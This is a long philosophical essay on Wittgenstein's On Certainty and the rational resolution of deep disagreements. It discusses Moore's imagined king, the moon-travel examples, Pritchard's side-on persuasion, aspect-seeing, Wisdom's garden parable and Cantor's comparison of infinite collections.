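Campolo thinks success in these conditions is worse than failure. People whose reasoning fails may notice and learn from it, but those who succeed by luck credit their own skill and carry on as before. Their reasoning habits get worse, which he considers both a moral and an intellectual failing. Suppose Moore recites the geological evidence and the king agrees because he admires Moore's confidence or is tired of the conversation. Moore will think he has proved his case and will use the same argument again.

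The philosopher David Adams gives the opposite advice. He says people can find out whether a disagreement is deep only by treating it as an ordinary one until they run out of reasons. Godden thinks the two differ mainly over whether people can recognise a deep disagreement before that point. He believes they sometimes can, but he does not conclude that they should then fall silent. People who cannot use reasons in the ordinary way can still ask questions, give examples and tell stories. Teachers do this daily, and they use reasons as well, to direct a learner's attention until he can go on by himself.

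This answers part of Campolo's warning. Teaching is a practice with its own skills, so a persuader who teaches does not need to depend on luck. The warning still applies to anyone who mistakes teaching for proof, so Moore needs to know at each step whether he is giving the king a reason or preparing him to see something as a reason.

### Three lessons for the king

Suppose the king is forty years old and his tutors have told him that the world began complete, with adults who seemed to remember earlier days. Moore first asks him questions, as Wittgenstein proposes in section 238, rather than arguing from geology. He learns that for events the king did not see, such as births in distant towns and the date of his brother's birth, the king relies on the palace register of births.

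Moore then shows him that the register begins ninety years ago. This immediately gives the king a reason to think the world is older than he is, because he already accepts that what the clerks write down is usually true. It is not enough to convince him, because his standards allow him to reply that the early pages came into being with the world, as the palace did. Moore can only offer a comparison. The king has never visited the northern towns, yet he does not think the clerks' reports from there are about nothing, so Moore can ask why he should treat years he has not seen differently. If the king accepts the comparison, he extends his idea of a reliable report to cover a time before his birth. The early pages then become good evidence for him, although he had learned nothing from them when he read them before.

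The second lesson uses a ruined tower. In section 85, Wittgenstein observes that we see people building and demolishing houses and so come to ask how long a house has been there. The king has seen this too. He has watched an abandoned barn fall down over thirty years, and a stone gatehouse of about his own age still has sharp edges, so he has reason to think that wind and rain would need more than forty years to wear a stone tower down this far. He can again reply that the tower began as a ruin. But if he has accepted the first lesson, he can find the mason's payment for the tower in the register. If he has not, he must suppose that the register and the ruin began already matching, and make another such assumption for every agreement that Moore can show him. Wittgenstein's remark about simplicity applies here.

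If Moore had begun with the third lesson, a cliff of layered rock, he could have said the same things about it without giving the king any reason to believe that the earth is old. Wittgenstein asks how anyone comes to ask how old a mountain is, and whether all people think of the earth as a body that may come into being and pass away. The king's tutors have already taught him that the earth had a beginning, so he is closer to the geologist on this point than people who suppose it was always there are. But to him the bands in the cliff are only stripes. Moore takes him to the bank of an old lake, where each spring flood leaves a thin layer of mud. They count down from the top and find thicker layers at the years when the register records great floods. There are thousands more layers beneath these. The king now has a reason to believe that the earth is far older than any record of his family,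 and he can apply what he has learned to the cliff.

Moore needed persuasion only for the comparison between unseen years and unseen towns, since the other steps mostly used what the king already believed or had just learned. Moore can also check whether he has succeeded by luck. A king who has learned something, rather than merely given in, will do more than repeat that the earth is old. He will date a second ruin by himself, or notice that a page of the register must be out of order.

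He might also do all this and still say that the world began with him. He plans his bridges by flood marks older than he is and names his ancestors correctly, but he recites the old doctrine at festivals. In section 89 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein asks what the practical effects of such a belief would be. If this king's belief has none outside the festivals, Moore has nothing more to teach him, and Kusch's suggestion that we should tolerate the difference seems right. It seems much less right for a king who refuses to repair a dam because the flood that broke it happened before he was born.

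### The pupil who keeps doubting

In March 1951, Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who keeps interrupting his teacher's explanations with doubts about whether things exist and what words mean. The teacher replies, "Stop interrupting me and do as I tell you", and adds that so far the boy's doubts make no sense at all. The boy also doubts the truth of history, whether the table is there when nobody is looking at it, and whether nature will go on as it has before. Wittgenstein thinks the teacher would be right to feel that these doubts only hold up the lesson. He compares the pupil to someone who opens a drawer, does not find what he wants, closes it, waits, and opens it again to see if the thing is there now. The pupil has not learned to ask questions, just as this person has not learned to look for things.

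Unlike the pupil, the king asks whether the early pages of the register are reliable because he has a definite belief that conflicts with them, and Moore owes him an answer. The pupil has no rival account, and no answer would satisfy him, since he could doubt that too. When the pupil refuses to believe that a mountain has been there beyond human memory, Wittgenstein says that he has no grounds for his suspicion. The king has grounds, although they are bad ones. If Moore told the king to stop interrupting, he would be treating somebody who already knows how to reason as a beginner.

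The teacher's order also resembles what the king's tutors must have done. They told a child what to believe before he could judge it, and Wittgenstein says that every child learns this way: "Doubt comes after belief." In section 107 he says that one can bring up a child to believe in God or to believe that there is none, and the child will then produce apparently telling grounds for that belief. So neither the king's ability to defend his belief nor a schoolboy's ability to defend ours shows that his teachers educated him.

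The teacher can claim that the silence he demands is temporary. Wittgenstein says in section 161 that he accepted an enormous amount on human authority, and then found that his own experience confirmed some of it and disconfirmed some. A pupil who has learned history can discover that his schoolbook has the wrong date for a battle, and can correct his teacher with the methods the teacher taught him. The king's tutors gave him a single answer for everything that seems older than he is, and it fits whatever he may dig up, so no discovery about the past could lead him to correct them.

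The teacher is as immovable as the tutors on whether the earth existed a hundred years ago, so the contrast is not complete. When Wittgenstein imagines someone suggesting that everyone who told us so might be wrong, he has people answer "Nonsense!" and asks whether this is an argument or simply the rejection of an idea. But he denies that belief in history is hollow, as the pupil's doubt is, because "there is so much that this connects up with". These connections let the learner check what he hears, even if none of them tests the certainty itself. For example, once Moore has taught the king to use the early pages of the register, the king can use them to show that Moore has named the wrong man as his grandfather.

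## People who say they have been to the moon

Unlike the king's belief, which was false when his tutors taught it to him, Wittgenstein's certainty that no one had ever been on the moon was true when he wrote about it. It became false eighteen years after he died. In section 106 of *On Certainty*, he imagines that an adult has told a child he once went to the moon. Wittgenstein tells the child that the man was joking and that nobody can climb or fly so far. He then asks what he could reply if the child insisted that there may be a way he doesn't know about. He asks the same about a tribe whose adults believe that people sometimes go to the moon, perhaps because they interpret their dreams that way, but grant that no ordinary means would take anyone there.

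In section 108 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein says that our whole system of physics forbids us to believe such a story. Anyone who told it would have to explain how the traveller overcame gravity and lived without an atmosphere. Suppose they replied that they don't know how one gets to the moon, but that those who get there know at once where they are, and that even we can't explain everything. Wittgenstein writes that we would feel intellectually very distant from them. He is blunter in section 286, where he says that we all believe it is impossible to get to the moon, and that other people might believe it sometimes happens, but however sure they are, "they are wrong and we know it". He adds that their system of knowledge, compared with ours, is "evidently the poorer one by far".

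Michael Williams, who thinks that the oracle-users have physics to learn, relies on section 286 to argue that Wittgenstein was no relativist. The section does show that Wittgenstein was willing to rank systems, but not that his ranking is neutral. He compares the two systems by what we count as knowledge, and a relativist who admits to judging by his own standards could do the same. We also can't learn from a ranking how to change the tribe's mind. Pritchard points out that Williams eventually concedes, in a 2007 paper defending Wittgenstein's approach against the charge of relativism, that there may be no rational way to resolve such disagreements.

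Wittgenstein also failed to separate the claim that no one had been to the moon from the claim that no one ever could. In 1950, only the first was true. So although the tribe was right that people can get there, no one had yet done so, and the 1969 moon landing did not mean that their dreams had been real journeys.

### The river and its bed

Sections 94 to 99 describe how a certainty can stop being one. Wittgenstein imagines that some propositions that look like ordinary statements of fact have hardened and act as channels for others that remain fluid. Over time, fluid propositions can harden and hard ones can become fluid. He compares this to a river in which the water moves over the bed and the bed can also shift, though he sees no sharp division between the two movements. The bank is partly hard rock, which changes imperceptibly or not at all, and partly sand, which the river washes away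 in one place and deposits in another. He denies that logic is an empirical science, so the rock presumably includes the laws of logic.

In section 98 he adds that people may treat the same proposition at one time as something to test by experience and at another as "a rule of testing". If a man in a pub had said in 1950 that he had been to the moon, nobody would have checked his story. His listeners knew that no one had been there, so they would have concluded that he was joking, drunk or ill. By 1970 they could have asked his name and checked it against a short list of astronauts. The belief that people landed on the moon in 1969 later became a rule of testing too. In July 1969 people followed the news to find out whether the landing had succeeded, but if a woman now remembers watching it in the summer of 1965, we use the date of the landing to correct her memory.

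Section 144 helps to explain why such changes are slow. Wittgenstein says there that what stands fast is "held fast by what lies around it", not obvious in itself. In 1950 many other beliefs surrounded the belief that no one could reach the moon, for example that aeroplanes need air, that whatever goes up comes down, and that no serious newspaper had ever reported such a trip. Nobody could drop the belief about the moon without changing some of the others. As those changed, less and less held it in place, so people gave it up gradually.

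Pritchard prefers the image of the river to that of the hinge because people can move a hinge at will but cannot choose their certainties. He also takes the river to suggest that everybody is swept along together. The text supports this idea less, since it leaves open that the tribe has its own river.

It is also uncertain how far we can rely on the image. According to Maddy's *Wittgenstein on Hinges*, the editors selected sections 66 to 299 from several notebooks that also contained remarks on colour and psychology, and Wittgenstein was unhappy with his work from that period. These sections include the river and most of the remarks about the moon. Maddy suggests that in a finished work Wittgenstein would have given the theory of hinges to one voice in a dialogue, without endorsing it. But in the book's last pages, which he wrote within days of his death, he still uses the example of the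 moon, saying that it would be idiotic to add "but I may be mistaken" to the statement that he has never been there.

### From 1950 to 1969

Wittgenstein had trained as an aeronautical engineer, but he was wrong that physics forbade the trip. Newton's theory of gravity implies that an object that leaves the earth at about 11.2 kilometres per second will not fall back. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

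v = u × ln(M / m)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the mass of the rocket with its fuel, m is its mass after the fuel has burned, and ln is the natural logarithm. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a rocket needs M to be about 42 times m to reach 11.2 kilometres per second, even if we ignore air resistance and gravity during the climb. Nobody could build tanks and engines light enough for that. But if the rocket drops an empty first stage halfway to that speed, each stage has to supply only 5.6 kilometres per second, and the ratio for each falls to about 6.5. So people already knew, on paper, how a traveller could overcome gravity.

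Some people had been taking the question seriously for years, and the British Interplanetary Society published a design for a moon ship in 1939. Johnson, in *Deep Disagreement, Hinge Commitments, and Intellectual Humility*, explains that Williams ties a certainty to a kind of inquiry, so historians must take for granted that the world did not begin five minutes ago, but a philosopher discussing scepticism need not. Pritchard instead ties a certainty to a person, whatever she is inquiring into. Williams's account fits the early history of space travel well. In 1950 a court hearing an alibi could take for granted that the moon was out of reach, while engineers were working out how to get there.

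Suppose a schoolteacher told her class in 1950 that nobody would ever go to the moon. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and radio amateurs picked up its signal. Two years later a Soviet probe hit the moon. In 1961 Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in a sealed capsule and came back alive, which helped to show how people could survive without an atmosphere. Another Soviet probe landed softly on the moon in 1966 and sent back photographs. Three Americans flew round the moon in December 1968, and seven months later two others walked on it. The teacher learned all this from newspapers, radio and television, which she had always trusted about wars and elections. In 1950 she would have asked a man who said he had been to the moon how he overcame gravity and how he breathed, and by 1969 she could get answers to those questions.

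If any of her steps was unreasoned, it might be her trust in the reports, which she could not check. But she had relied on the same kind of trust in 1950, when she accepted from other people that the moon was far away and had no air. The unreasoned step might instead be starting to take the idea seriously. Wittgenstein says in section 117 that the supposition that he had been on the moon would strike him as idle, because it would not connect with anything in his life. By 1960 the idea that somebody might soon go there connected with a good deal, including what her pupils wanted to be when they grew up. She may simply have got used to it, as most people probably did. Even so, she had good reasons available at every stage, and she would have needed bad ones to hold out. President Kennedy's wish to beat the Soviet Union helps explain why the trip took place, but it was no evidence that the trip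 was possible, and it does not explain why she believed the reports.

The reasons she already accepted were therefore enough to make her give up a certainty, without the kind of persuasion Wittgenstein mentions in section 612. In 1950 her belief functioned as a certainty and not just a well-supported opinion, since people used it to dismiss stories without checking them. But little else depended on it. In section 492 Wittgenstein asks how he would react if something that had seemed immune to doubt turned out to be false. He might react as he would to any false belief, or he might feel that he had lost the ground for making any judgements at all. In 1969 people could say "I should never have thought it!" and go on trusting their eyes, their arithmetic and their newspapers. The king had to change far more, because he had to learn a new use for his oldest records.

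### Pritchard's side-on persuasion

Pritchard uses the moon example to explain how people can change their certainties rationally even though they do not hold them for reasons. He thinks a reason for or against something must be more certain than the thing itself. Nothing is more certain to a person than her certainties, so she can have no reason for or against them. If we point out that she has no grounds for believing she has hands, she will go on picking things up as before.

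He traces the problem to John Henry Newman, a nineteenth-century English theologian whom Wittgenstein mentions in the first section of *On Certainty*. Newman conceded that religious belief has commitments at its core that do not rest on reasons, but argued that this is no special fault, because the same is true of all belief. If he was right, a believer and an unbeliever are equally entitled to judge by what each takes for granted, which looks like relativism.

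To avoid this result, Pritchard argues that people's certainties differ less than they seem to. One person is certain that she is speaking Chinese, and another that he is speaking English. Pritchard thinks both certainties express a single overarching commitment, that one is not radically and fundamentally in error. He calls this the über hinge commitment. Everyone has it and nobody gives it up, but the particular certainties that express it depend on the rest of a person's beliefs.

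To doubt that he had never been to the moon, a man in 1950 would have had to doubt much of what he believed about rockets, recent history and his own life. Pritchard imagines a generation for whom space travel is common. One of them might wonder whether she had been to the moon, much as Pritchard can wonder whether he has ever been to Norwich, an English city he might have passed through on a childhood holiday. If she was wrong, she would be wrong about only one trip. What it makes sense to doubt can also change within minutes. Normally it makes no sense to check that one has hands by looking, but it does for someone who wakes up in hospital after a serious car accident.

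Pritchard concludes that attacking a certainty head-on is fruitless, and that a persuader should instead use the beliefs and certainties both sides share to change the other person's wider beliefs. As these change, different certainties will come to express the same overarching commitment. He calls this approach "side-on" and considers it fully rational because ordinary changes of belief can be rational. The persuader also risks losing some of his own certainties, because the other person can work on his beliefs in the same way. Few people would take that risk if they thought of persuasion as something that missionaries do to natives.

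He expects the process to be slow, and admits that some people may be too attached to their outlook to change. But he thinks relativism would follow only if there were no common ground even in principle. Following Davidson's argument about interpretation, he holds that people who can understand each other always share some.

The overarching commitment does not supply this common ground. Wittgenstein's tribe and its critics can each be certain that they are not radically in error, but this gives neither side an argument to offer the other. They can use the other things they agree about, such as where the moon is and how far a man can jump. So Pritchard's method depends on whether this agreement is relevant to the dispute.

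Whether a change of mind is rational also depends on how the wider beliefs change. Suppose a government removes one detail about a massacre from its schoolbooks each year. Forty years later, everybody takes it for granted that nothing happened in that town. It was not unreasonable for pupils to trust their books, and no single edition changed much, but reasons did not settle what people believe about the town. The schoolteacher's beliefs changed just as gradually and indirectly, but the reports she trusted originated with astronauts, while the schoolbooks were changed by an editor with something to hide. The river image does not distinguish the two cases, because water wears away sand whatever sets it moving. A gradual shift therefore doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind rationally. The moon case proves that a person can lose a certainty for good reasons, but not that every certainty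 can be lost that way.

### Gariazzo's four conditions

Gariazzo denies that the moon example shows how to resolve a disagreement. If John says in the morning that Mary is in bed, and Ann says at night that she isn't, they may both be right. Similarly, someone who said in 1950 that he had never been to the moon does not disagree with someone who says in 2150 that she has. This is a sound objection to Pritchard's example, but not to Wittgenstein's, because Wittgenstein's tribe and its critics are talking about the same time. Gariazzo also reports that Pritchard has since changed his account of deep disagreement. Pritchard now thinks that such disagreements concern, directly or indirectly, questions of value that are deeply important to people's lives, and that there can be none about having been to the moon, because every rational person can agree on the answer. The example that best explains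 his method therefore no longer counts as a deep disagreement, which is what the method was supposed to resolve.

Gariazzo finds a better test in another of Pritchard's cases, the seventeenth-century dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the earth goes round the sun. In his reconstruction, which he does not offer as history, better telescopes could have changed Bellarmine's mind rationally, given four conditions:

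1. Bellarmine takes it as a certainty that the Bible is a source of evidence about where the heavenly bodies are.
2. He also takes as a certainty some principle for choosing between explanations, such as preferring the one that predicts more, and gives it priority if the two conflict.
3. He recognises the same observations as Galileo and later astronomers.
4. Those observations, judged by that principle, favour Galileo.

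Bellarmine would then hold two certainties that conflict only once he learns something new, and he would already be committed to keeping one of them. The real Bellarmine wrote in 1615 that if someone demonstrated that the earth moves, it would be better to say that we do not understand Scripture than to call what had been demonstrated false. Gariazzo accepts that such a disagreement can be deep and still have a rational resolution. Without the second or third condition, the two men can still understand each other perfectly well, but it is hard to see how they could settle their dispute. Davidson's argument guarantees agreement about observable events and basic logic, but Gariazzo thinks people may need to agree on much more than that to resolve a deep disagreement.

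Pritchard could reply that anyone who is really looking for the truth will satisfy these conditions. In an earlier paper he described a truth-seeker as someone who responds to evidence more or less as the scientific community does now. Gariazzo objects that this assumes relativism is false. More recently, Pritchard has required only that the parties be minimally rational, which excludes incoherence, stubbornness and dogmatism, but people can meet this standard and still disagree about what counts as evidence. The dilemma is a good argument against Pritchard's claim that every deep disagreement has a rational resolution. It is a weaker argument for Gariazzo's own presumption that many have no such resolution, because he relies on imagined cases and does not count real ones.

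The schoolteacher met all four conditions, with the claim that the moon is out of reach taking the place of the Bible. Wittgenstein's tribe may not meet the second, since people say "even you can't explain everything" when they do not rank explanation very highly. If someone had shown the tribe photographs of the astronauts in 1969, they might have thought that we could now do what they had been doing all along. They already believed that people went to the moon, and the photographs do not show whether sleepers go there too.

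Victoria Lavorerio's account of deep disagreement helps to explain why the same photographs have such different effects. *Cognitive Peerhood, Epistemic Disdain, and Affective Polarisation* (Lavorerio 2023) counts a disagreement as deep when it involves many connected issues, including how to resolve it. If two people disagree about how to resolve their dispute, one of them cannot simply present evidence and expect the other to weigh it as she does. Lavorerio's *Fogelin's Theory of Deep Disagreements* interprets Fogelin as a relativist of distance, a position Kusch took from Bernard Williams. This fits Wittgenstein's remark about how distant we would feel from the tribe. A defender of Pritchard can answer that evidence need not be neutral about everything, as long as both sides accept it on the point at issue. We could watch a sleeper all night and show the tribe that he never left his hut.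 That would count against their belief if they think his body makes the journey, but not if they think only his soul does.

### What people take certainties to be

Side-on persuasion can also fail because a certainty affects which other beliefs a person is willing to change. In Johnson's example, Alex opposes abortion and holds as a certainty that God implants a soul at conception. Her view on abortion responds only to reasons that do not threaten this certainty, a limit he calls a "reasons blind spot". An atheist might persuade her that other considerations sometimes justify abortion even if the foetus has a soul, but her belief about souls would be as firm as before. Johnson accepts most of Pritchard's theory, but he mentions side-on persuasion when he says that resolving a dispute over certainties must begin by non-rational means. He and Pritchard describe the same procedure but disagree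 about whether to call it rational.

One of Ranalli's objections to Pritchard suggests that the line between head-on and side-on persuasion is less clear than either of them assumes. Rodrigues and Silva (2025), in *É possível ser otimista sobre desacordos profundos?*, a Brazilian journal article on the prospects for settling such disputes, report his example of a man who sees a red wall and is told by a friend that it is a white wall lit by red lights. He is surer of what he sees than of what she says, but her remark still gives him a reason to doubt the colour. So a reason need not be more certain than the belief it weakens. Pritchard can reply that the colour of a wall is not a certainty. But a single sentence from a nurse might make a hospital patient start to doubt that he has both hands. Pritchard would say that the sentence changes the beliefs around the certainty. This is true, but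 it is hard to see why that should not count as giving the patient a reason to doubt.

Ranalli also thinks that Pritchard's theory makes deep disagreement hard to understand. If certainties have no rational basis, a geologist arguing with a creationist would have to say, "I am certain that the earth is millions of years old, but I have no reasons for it." If both admitted this, neither would seem to have more right to insist than the other. Johnson answers part of this by noting that a certainty still commits a person to the truth of something, so two people can contradict each other without having reasons. This explains why they disagree, but not why either should go on insisting. The geologist's best answer is that he has reasons for his figure of millions of years and takes for granted only something more general, such as that the earth has a long past.

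Rodrigues and Silva argue that a philosopher's view of deep disagreement depends largely on what that philosopher takes certainties to be. If certainties lie beyond rational assessment, nobody can rationally resolve a dispute over them. They find this pessimism in Pritchard's earlier work, where he denied that certainties are beliefs. For his later work, they list him among those who think certainties allow some rational assessment.

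The British philosopher Crispin Wright belongs to this more hopeful group. He holds that people are entitled to trust certain things without evidence, because they could not investigate anything otherwise. Rodrigues and Silva test his view with a story about an islander whose people forecast the weather by throwing a sacred stone. When the forecast fails, they say the thrower was out of tune with the gods. The islander has never met any evidence against the stone, so on Wright's view he is entitled to trust it. A storm washes up a sailor, the son of geographers, who needs a forecast before he can leave. Each man is entitled to his own method, but neither regards the other as an equally good judge of the evidence, so neither has any reason to give way. Wright's theory therefore allows both to respond rationally to the disagreement, but does not resolve it.

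They think Pritchard overlooks the same obstacle, and that people can overcome it by learning how the other person's system works from the inside. By rational persuasion they mean arguing from premises the hearer accepts, which are the reasons Wittgenstein says run out. Learning how someone thinks may reveal more such premises, but it cannot guarantee that there will be enough.

People may still make progress on who is the better judge, because they can answer that question separately for each subject. The sailor can regard the islander as hopeless about the stone and still trust him about local winds, since the islander has fished there all his life. If the sailor asks about the winds first, the islander may have more reason to listen when he brings up the barometer, and the sailor may learn of a change in the wind before his instruments show it.

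## Getting someone to see the same thing differently

The schoolteacher changed her mind about the moon because newspapers and broadcasts gave her new information, and Pritchard's side-on persuasion usually depends on new information too. Wittgenstein was also interested in changes of mind that don't need any. In Part II of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he describes looking at a face and noticing its likeness to another. He can see that the face hasn't changed, but he sees it differently. He calls this noticing an aspect. If one person can reasonably bring another to notice an aspect, then two people who have told each other everything they know may still have a reasonable way to change each other's minds.

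### The duck and the rabbit

Wittgenstein's best-known example is a line drawing of a head, which he took from the American psychologist Joseph Jastrow. Two long shapes on the left can be seen as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. Someone who has only noticed the rabbit will say "It's a rabbit", as she would of any other picture of a rabbit. She has no use for the words "I'm seeing it as a rabbit" until she notices the duck. If she copied the drawing before and after, the copies would match, but she could show the difference by pointing to photographs of ducks or saying which way the animal is looking. To Wittgenstein, the experience seems half seeing and half thinking.

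Philosophers use "aspect-seeing" for coming to see an unchanged thing as something else. Another person can help by pointing to a small dent on the right of the duck-rabbit's head and saying that it is the rabbit's mouth, or by changing the surroundings. Wittgenstein imagines someone who sees the figure among rabbits in one picture and among ducks in another, and doesn't notice that it is the same figure. It even makes sense to tell someone to see a figure in a certain way, whereas nobody can see a leaf green on request.

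The helper is using a very mild kind of persuasion, since he gives the viewer neither new information nor an argument. She could already see all the lines, and she may agree that the dent is where he says it is and still see only a duck. The drawing is a poor model for a disagreement because the duck and the rabbit are equally good ways of seeing it. To find out whether this sort of persuasion can be rational, we need cases where one way of seeing might be better than another.

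### Placing things side by side

Wittgenstein thought that philosophers get confused because they lack a clear view of how they use their own words, even though they know each separate use. In section 122 of the *Investigations* he says that they need a perspicuous presentation, an arrangement of familiar facts or examples that lets people see how they are connected, and that it is important to find or invent intermediate cases. His remarks on the anthropologist James Frazer include an example. A person may see little connection between a circle and a long, thin ellipse, but it becomes obvious if we draw a row of ellipses between them, each a little rounder than the last. We can show the connection this way without claiming that the ellipse developed out of the circle.

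He had already described criticism of the arts in much the same way in his lectures of 1930–33, which G. E. Moore attended. In *Aesthetic Argument and Perceptual Persuasion*, Shusterman quotes Moore's notes, according to which reasons in aesthetics are "of the nature of further descriptions". We can show someone what Brahms was aiming at by playing him many of Brahms's pieces, or by comparing Brahms with an author of the same period. Aesthetics only draws attention to things and places them side by side. If the other person then sees what we see and it still doesn't appeal to him, the discussion is over.

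Shusterman's own example is a critic who calls a love poem harsh. The critic points out that many of its words contain hard consonants such as *b*, *d* and *g*, and that its imagery resembles that of a bawdy song. Neither fact proves that the poem is harsh, because a tender poem might share both. But a reader who goes back to the poem with these remarks in mind may hear the harshness for himself.

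Wittgenstein describes his own experience of this in the *Lectures on Aesthetics*, which he gave in Cambridge in the summer of 1938 and his students wrote down (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Wittgenstein's Aesthetics*). He had read the eighteenth-century German poet Friedrich Klopstock and been moderately bored. Then he tried stressing the metre abnormally strongly and found the poems splendid. He also understood why Klopstock had printed the pattern of stresses in front of them. He read the poems again and again, and told other people, "Look! This is how they should be read."

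Wittgenstein did not think that everyone's response to a poem counts equally. If a Russian who knows no English is overwhelmed by an English sonnet, he says, we would conclude that the man doesn't know what is in it. An apprentice tailor who learns the rules for cutting a coat develops a more refined judgement, and may later decide that a coat is wrong even though it obeys the rules as he first learned them. A person therefore often needs training before anyone can show him an aspect.

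Later in the same course, Wittgenstein called what he was doing in philosophy "also persuasion". When someone denies that there is a difference between two things and he insists that there is, he is telling that person not to look at it like that. He said that he was "making propaganda for one style of thinking as opposed to another", and that the other style disgusted him. Unlike most propagandists, he announced what he was doing, and his students were free to argue with him, which makes the word "propaganda" less alarming. Rubio Marco says that whenever he speaks of persuasion, he treats understanding as a kind of seeing. This fits the lectures very well but *On Certainty* less well, since Wittgenstein does not say there what the missionaries did.

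In section 144 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein explains what it is for this kind of persuasion to succeed. He imagines a pupil learning to write out the numbers, and remarks that the pupil's ability to learn may come to an end at some point. He offers this as a picture rather than a report of something he has observed, and says the reader accepts the picture if he is now inclined to compare a given case with different pictures than before. "I have changed his way of looking at things", he writes, and then mentions Indian mathematicians who say "Look at this."

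Wittgenstein had read that some Indian mathematicians offered a geometrical figure with the words "Look at this" as a proof. For example, arrange sixteen dots in four rows of four. Someone who sees only rows can learn to see a single dot in one corner, with L-shaped borders of three, five and seven dots around it. The dots haven't changed, but the person can now see why 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 makes 16, and that the next border will have nine dots and bring the total to 25. If they couldn't go on like this, we would doubt that they had seen what we wanted to show them. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about a triangle. We say that someone sees it now one way and now another only if they can use the figure freely in those ways, so the experience depends on having mastered a technique.

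### Wisdom's garden

John Wisdom attended Wittgenstein's classes between 1934 and 1937, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Wisdom (1904-1993)*. In Wisdom's "Gods" (1944), two people return to their long-neglected garden and find a few of the old plants thriving among the weeds. One thinks a gardener has been coming. The neighbours have seen nobody, and the other person thinks a gardener would have dealt with the weeds. They examine the garden carefully and find out what usually happens to abandoned gardens. By the end they know the same facts and expect the same things to happen next, but one still says that a gardener comes, unseen and unheard, and the other says there is no gardener.

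John Wisdom argues that people who agree on the facts can still have something to discuss, as lawyers do in court. Two barristers may agree about everything that happened in an accident and still disagree about whether the driver took reasonable care. Suppose he was driving just under the speed limit past a school as the children were leaving. One barrister compares him to a driver whom an earlier court found negligent for passing an ice-cream van at a legal speed. The other compares him to a driver whom a court cleared after a child ran out from behind a hedge. Wisdom calls this connecting and disconnecting cases. The judge learns nothing new about the accident, and no calculation will tell him what to decide, but he would be wrong to toss a coin. Wisdom says that such reasons support a conclusion together, like the legs of a chair, rather than one after another, like the links of a chain.

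The comparison with a court makes the argument in the garden look more orderly than it is. A judge is bound by earlier decisions, so a barrister who cites one gives him a reason by standards he already accepts. The two people in the garden have no earlier decisions about invisible gardeners, and nobody has the job of settling their dispute. One may still point out that the colours of the surviving flowers go well together, and the other may reply that these are simply the hardiest plants. Each remark may change how the other person sees the garden, but they have not agreed beforehand how much such remarks should count.

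In *Theology and Falsification*, Flew turned Wisdom's story into a challenge to religious believers. In his version, which *Parable of the Invisible Gardener* summarises, two explorers find flowers in a jungle clearing. They keep watch, put up electric fences and bring in bloodhounds, but find no gardener, and one of them still believes in one. Flew asks what would have to happen to disprove God's love or existence. This is a fair question for someone who believes that a gardener really comes, but less fair for someone who only wants others to notice how the flowers are arranged. Wisdom's believer does say that someone comes, and even a way of seeing needs something like Flew's test. If he sees care in the garden whether the flowers thrive or die, the flowers he points to aren't his reason for seeing it.

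### Counting the squares

Mathematicians once had to choose between two ways of looking at infinite collections. Three of the numbers from 1 to 10 are squares (1, 4 and 9), and we can show in two ways that there are fewer squares than numbers. We can pair the squares with 1, 2 and 3, which leaves 4 to 10 without partners. Or we can say that the squares are only part of the ten numbers, and a part is smaller than the whole. The two methods always agree about finite collections, so someone counting sheep never has to say which one she means by "fewer".

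The two methods give different answers about all the whole numbers from 1 upwards:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | … |

Each whole number can be paired with its square, with none left over on either side, so by pairing there are as many squares as numbers. But the squares are only part of the numbers, since 2, 3 and 5 are missing, so if a part must be smaller than the whole, there are fewer squares. Galileo discussed this in 1638 and concluded that the words "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities. In the 1870s the German mathematician Georg Cantor took the pairing that Galileo already knew about and adopted it as his test of whether two infinite collections have the same size.

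Cantor's choice to compare collections by pairing off their members had a lot in its favour. A host can find out whether she has as many chairs as guests by asking everyone to sit down, without counting. Checking whether one collection is part of the other doesn't help her, because the guests are not part of the chairs. For the same reason, we can't use that method to find out whether there are more squares than prime numbers.

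In 1947 the logician Kurt Gödel argued that we have no real choice about how to compare the sizes of infinite collections. We surely want the number of things in a collection to stay the same if we change only their properties, such as colour or position. Imagine an endless row of counters numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Someone paints over each number and writes its square instead. The counters are the same, but they now show only squares. If there are fewer squares than numbers, there must be fewer counters than before, which seems absurd.

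This is a strong argument for pairing, but it doesn't show that any earlier rule compelled Cantor to adopt it. Before him, people believed both that repainting things does not change how many there are and that a part is smaller than the whole, and they had never needed to give up either belief. More recently, the mathematicians Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso have worked out a consistent theory of infinite sizes in which a part is always smaller than the whole, but it requires arbitrary decisions. For example, from 1 to 9 there is one more odd number than there are even numbers, while from 1 to 10 there are equally many of each. For all the whole numbers, the theory can be set up to give either result. With pairing, there are equally many odd and even numbers.

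Pairing can also show that some infinite collections differ in size. Suppose someone claims to have listed all the endless decimals between 0 and 1, pairing each with a whole number. We can write a new decimal using only the digits 4 and 5, choosing its first digit to differ from the first digit of the first decimal on the list, its second to differ from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new decimal differs from every decimal on the list, so the list was incomplete. By Cantor's test, there are more decimals than whole numbers.

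Wittgenstein found no mistake in the pairing of numbers with squares, but he objected to what people said about such results. In notes from 1929–30, he says that the rule pairing each number with its double gives a partner to any number we choose, but does not match the whole class of numbers with a part of itself. He thought an endless series is a rule for going on, not a huge finished collection that we can measure against another.

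His later remarks on mathematics discuss the argument with the decimals. He thought the honest conclusion was that decimals are less like whole numbers than we had supposed. Instead, people talk as though someone had compared two enormous things and found one bigger. He called this dangerous because it makes the formation of a concept look like a fact of nature.

In the 1938 lectures he also blamed the charm of Cantor's language, especially of the idea that a mathematician's imagination can go beyond all limits. He said he had pulled apart a proof by someone called Ursell, who then said that it still had a charm for him. Wittgenstein could only answer that it had none for him, and that he loathed it. The following year, he discussed the German mathematician David Hilbert's remark that nobody would drive mathematicians out of the paradise Cantor had created. Wittgenstein told his class that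 he wouldn't dream of trying to drive anyone out. He would try to show them that it was not a paradise, so that they would leave of their own accord.

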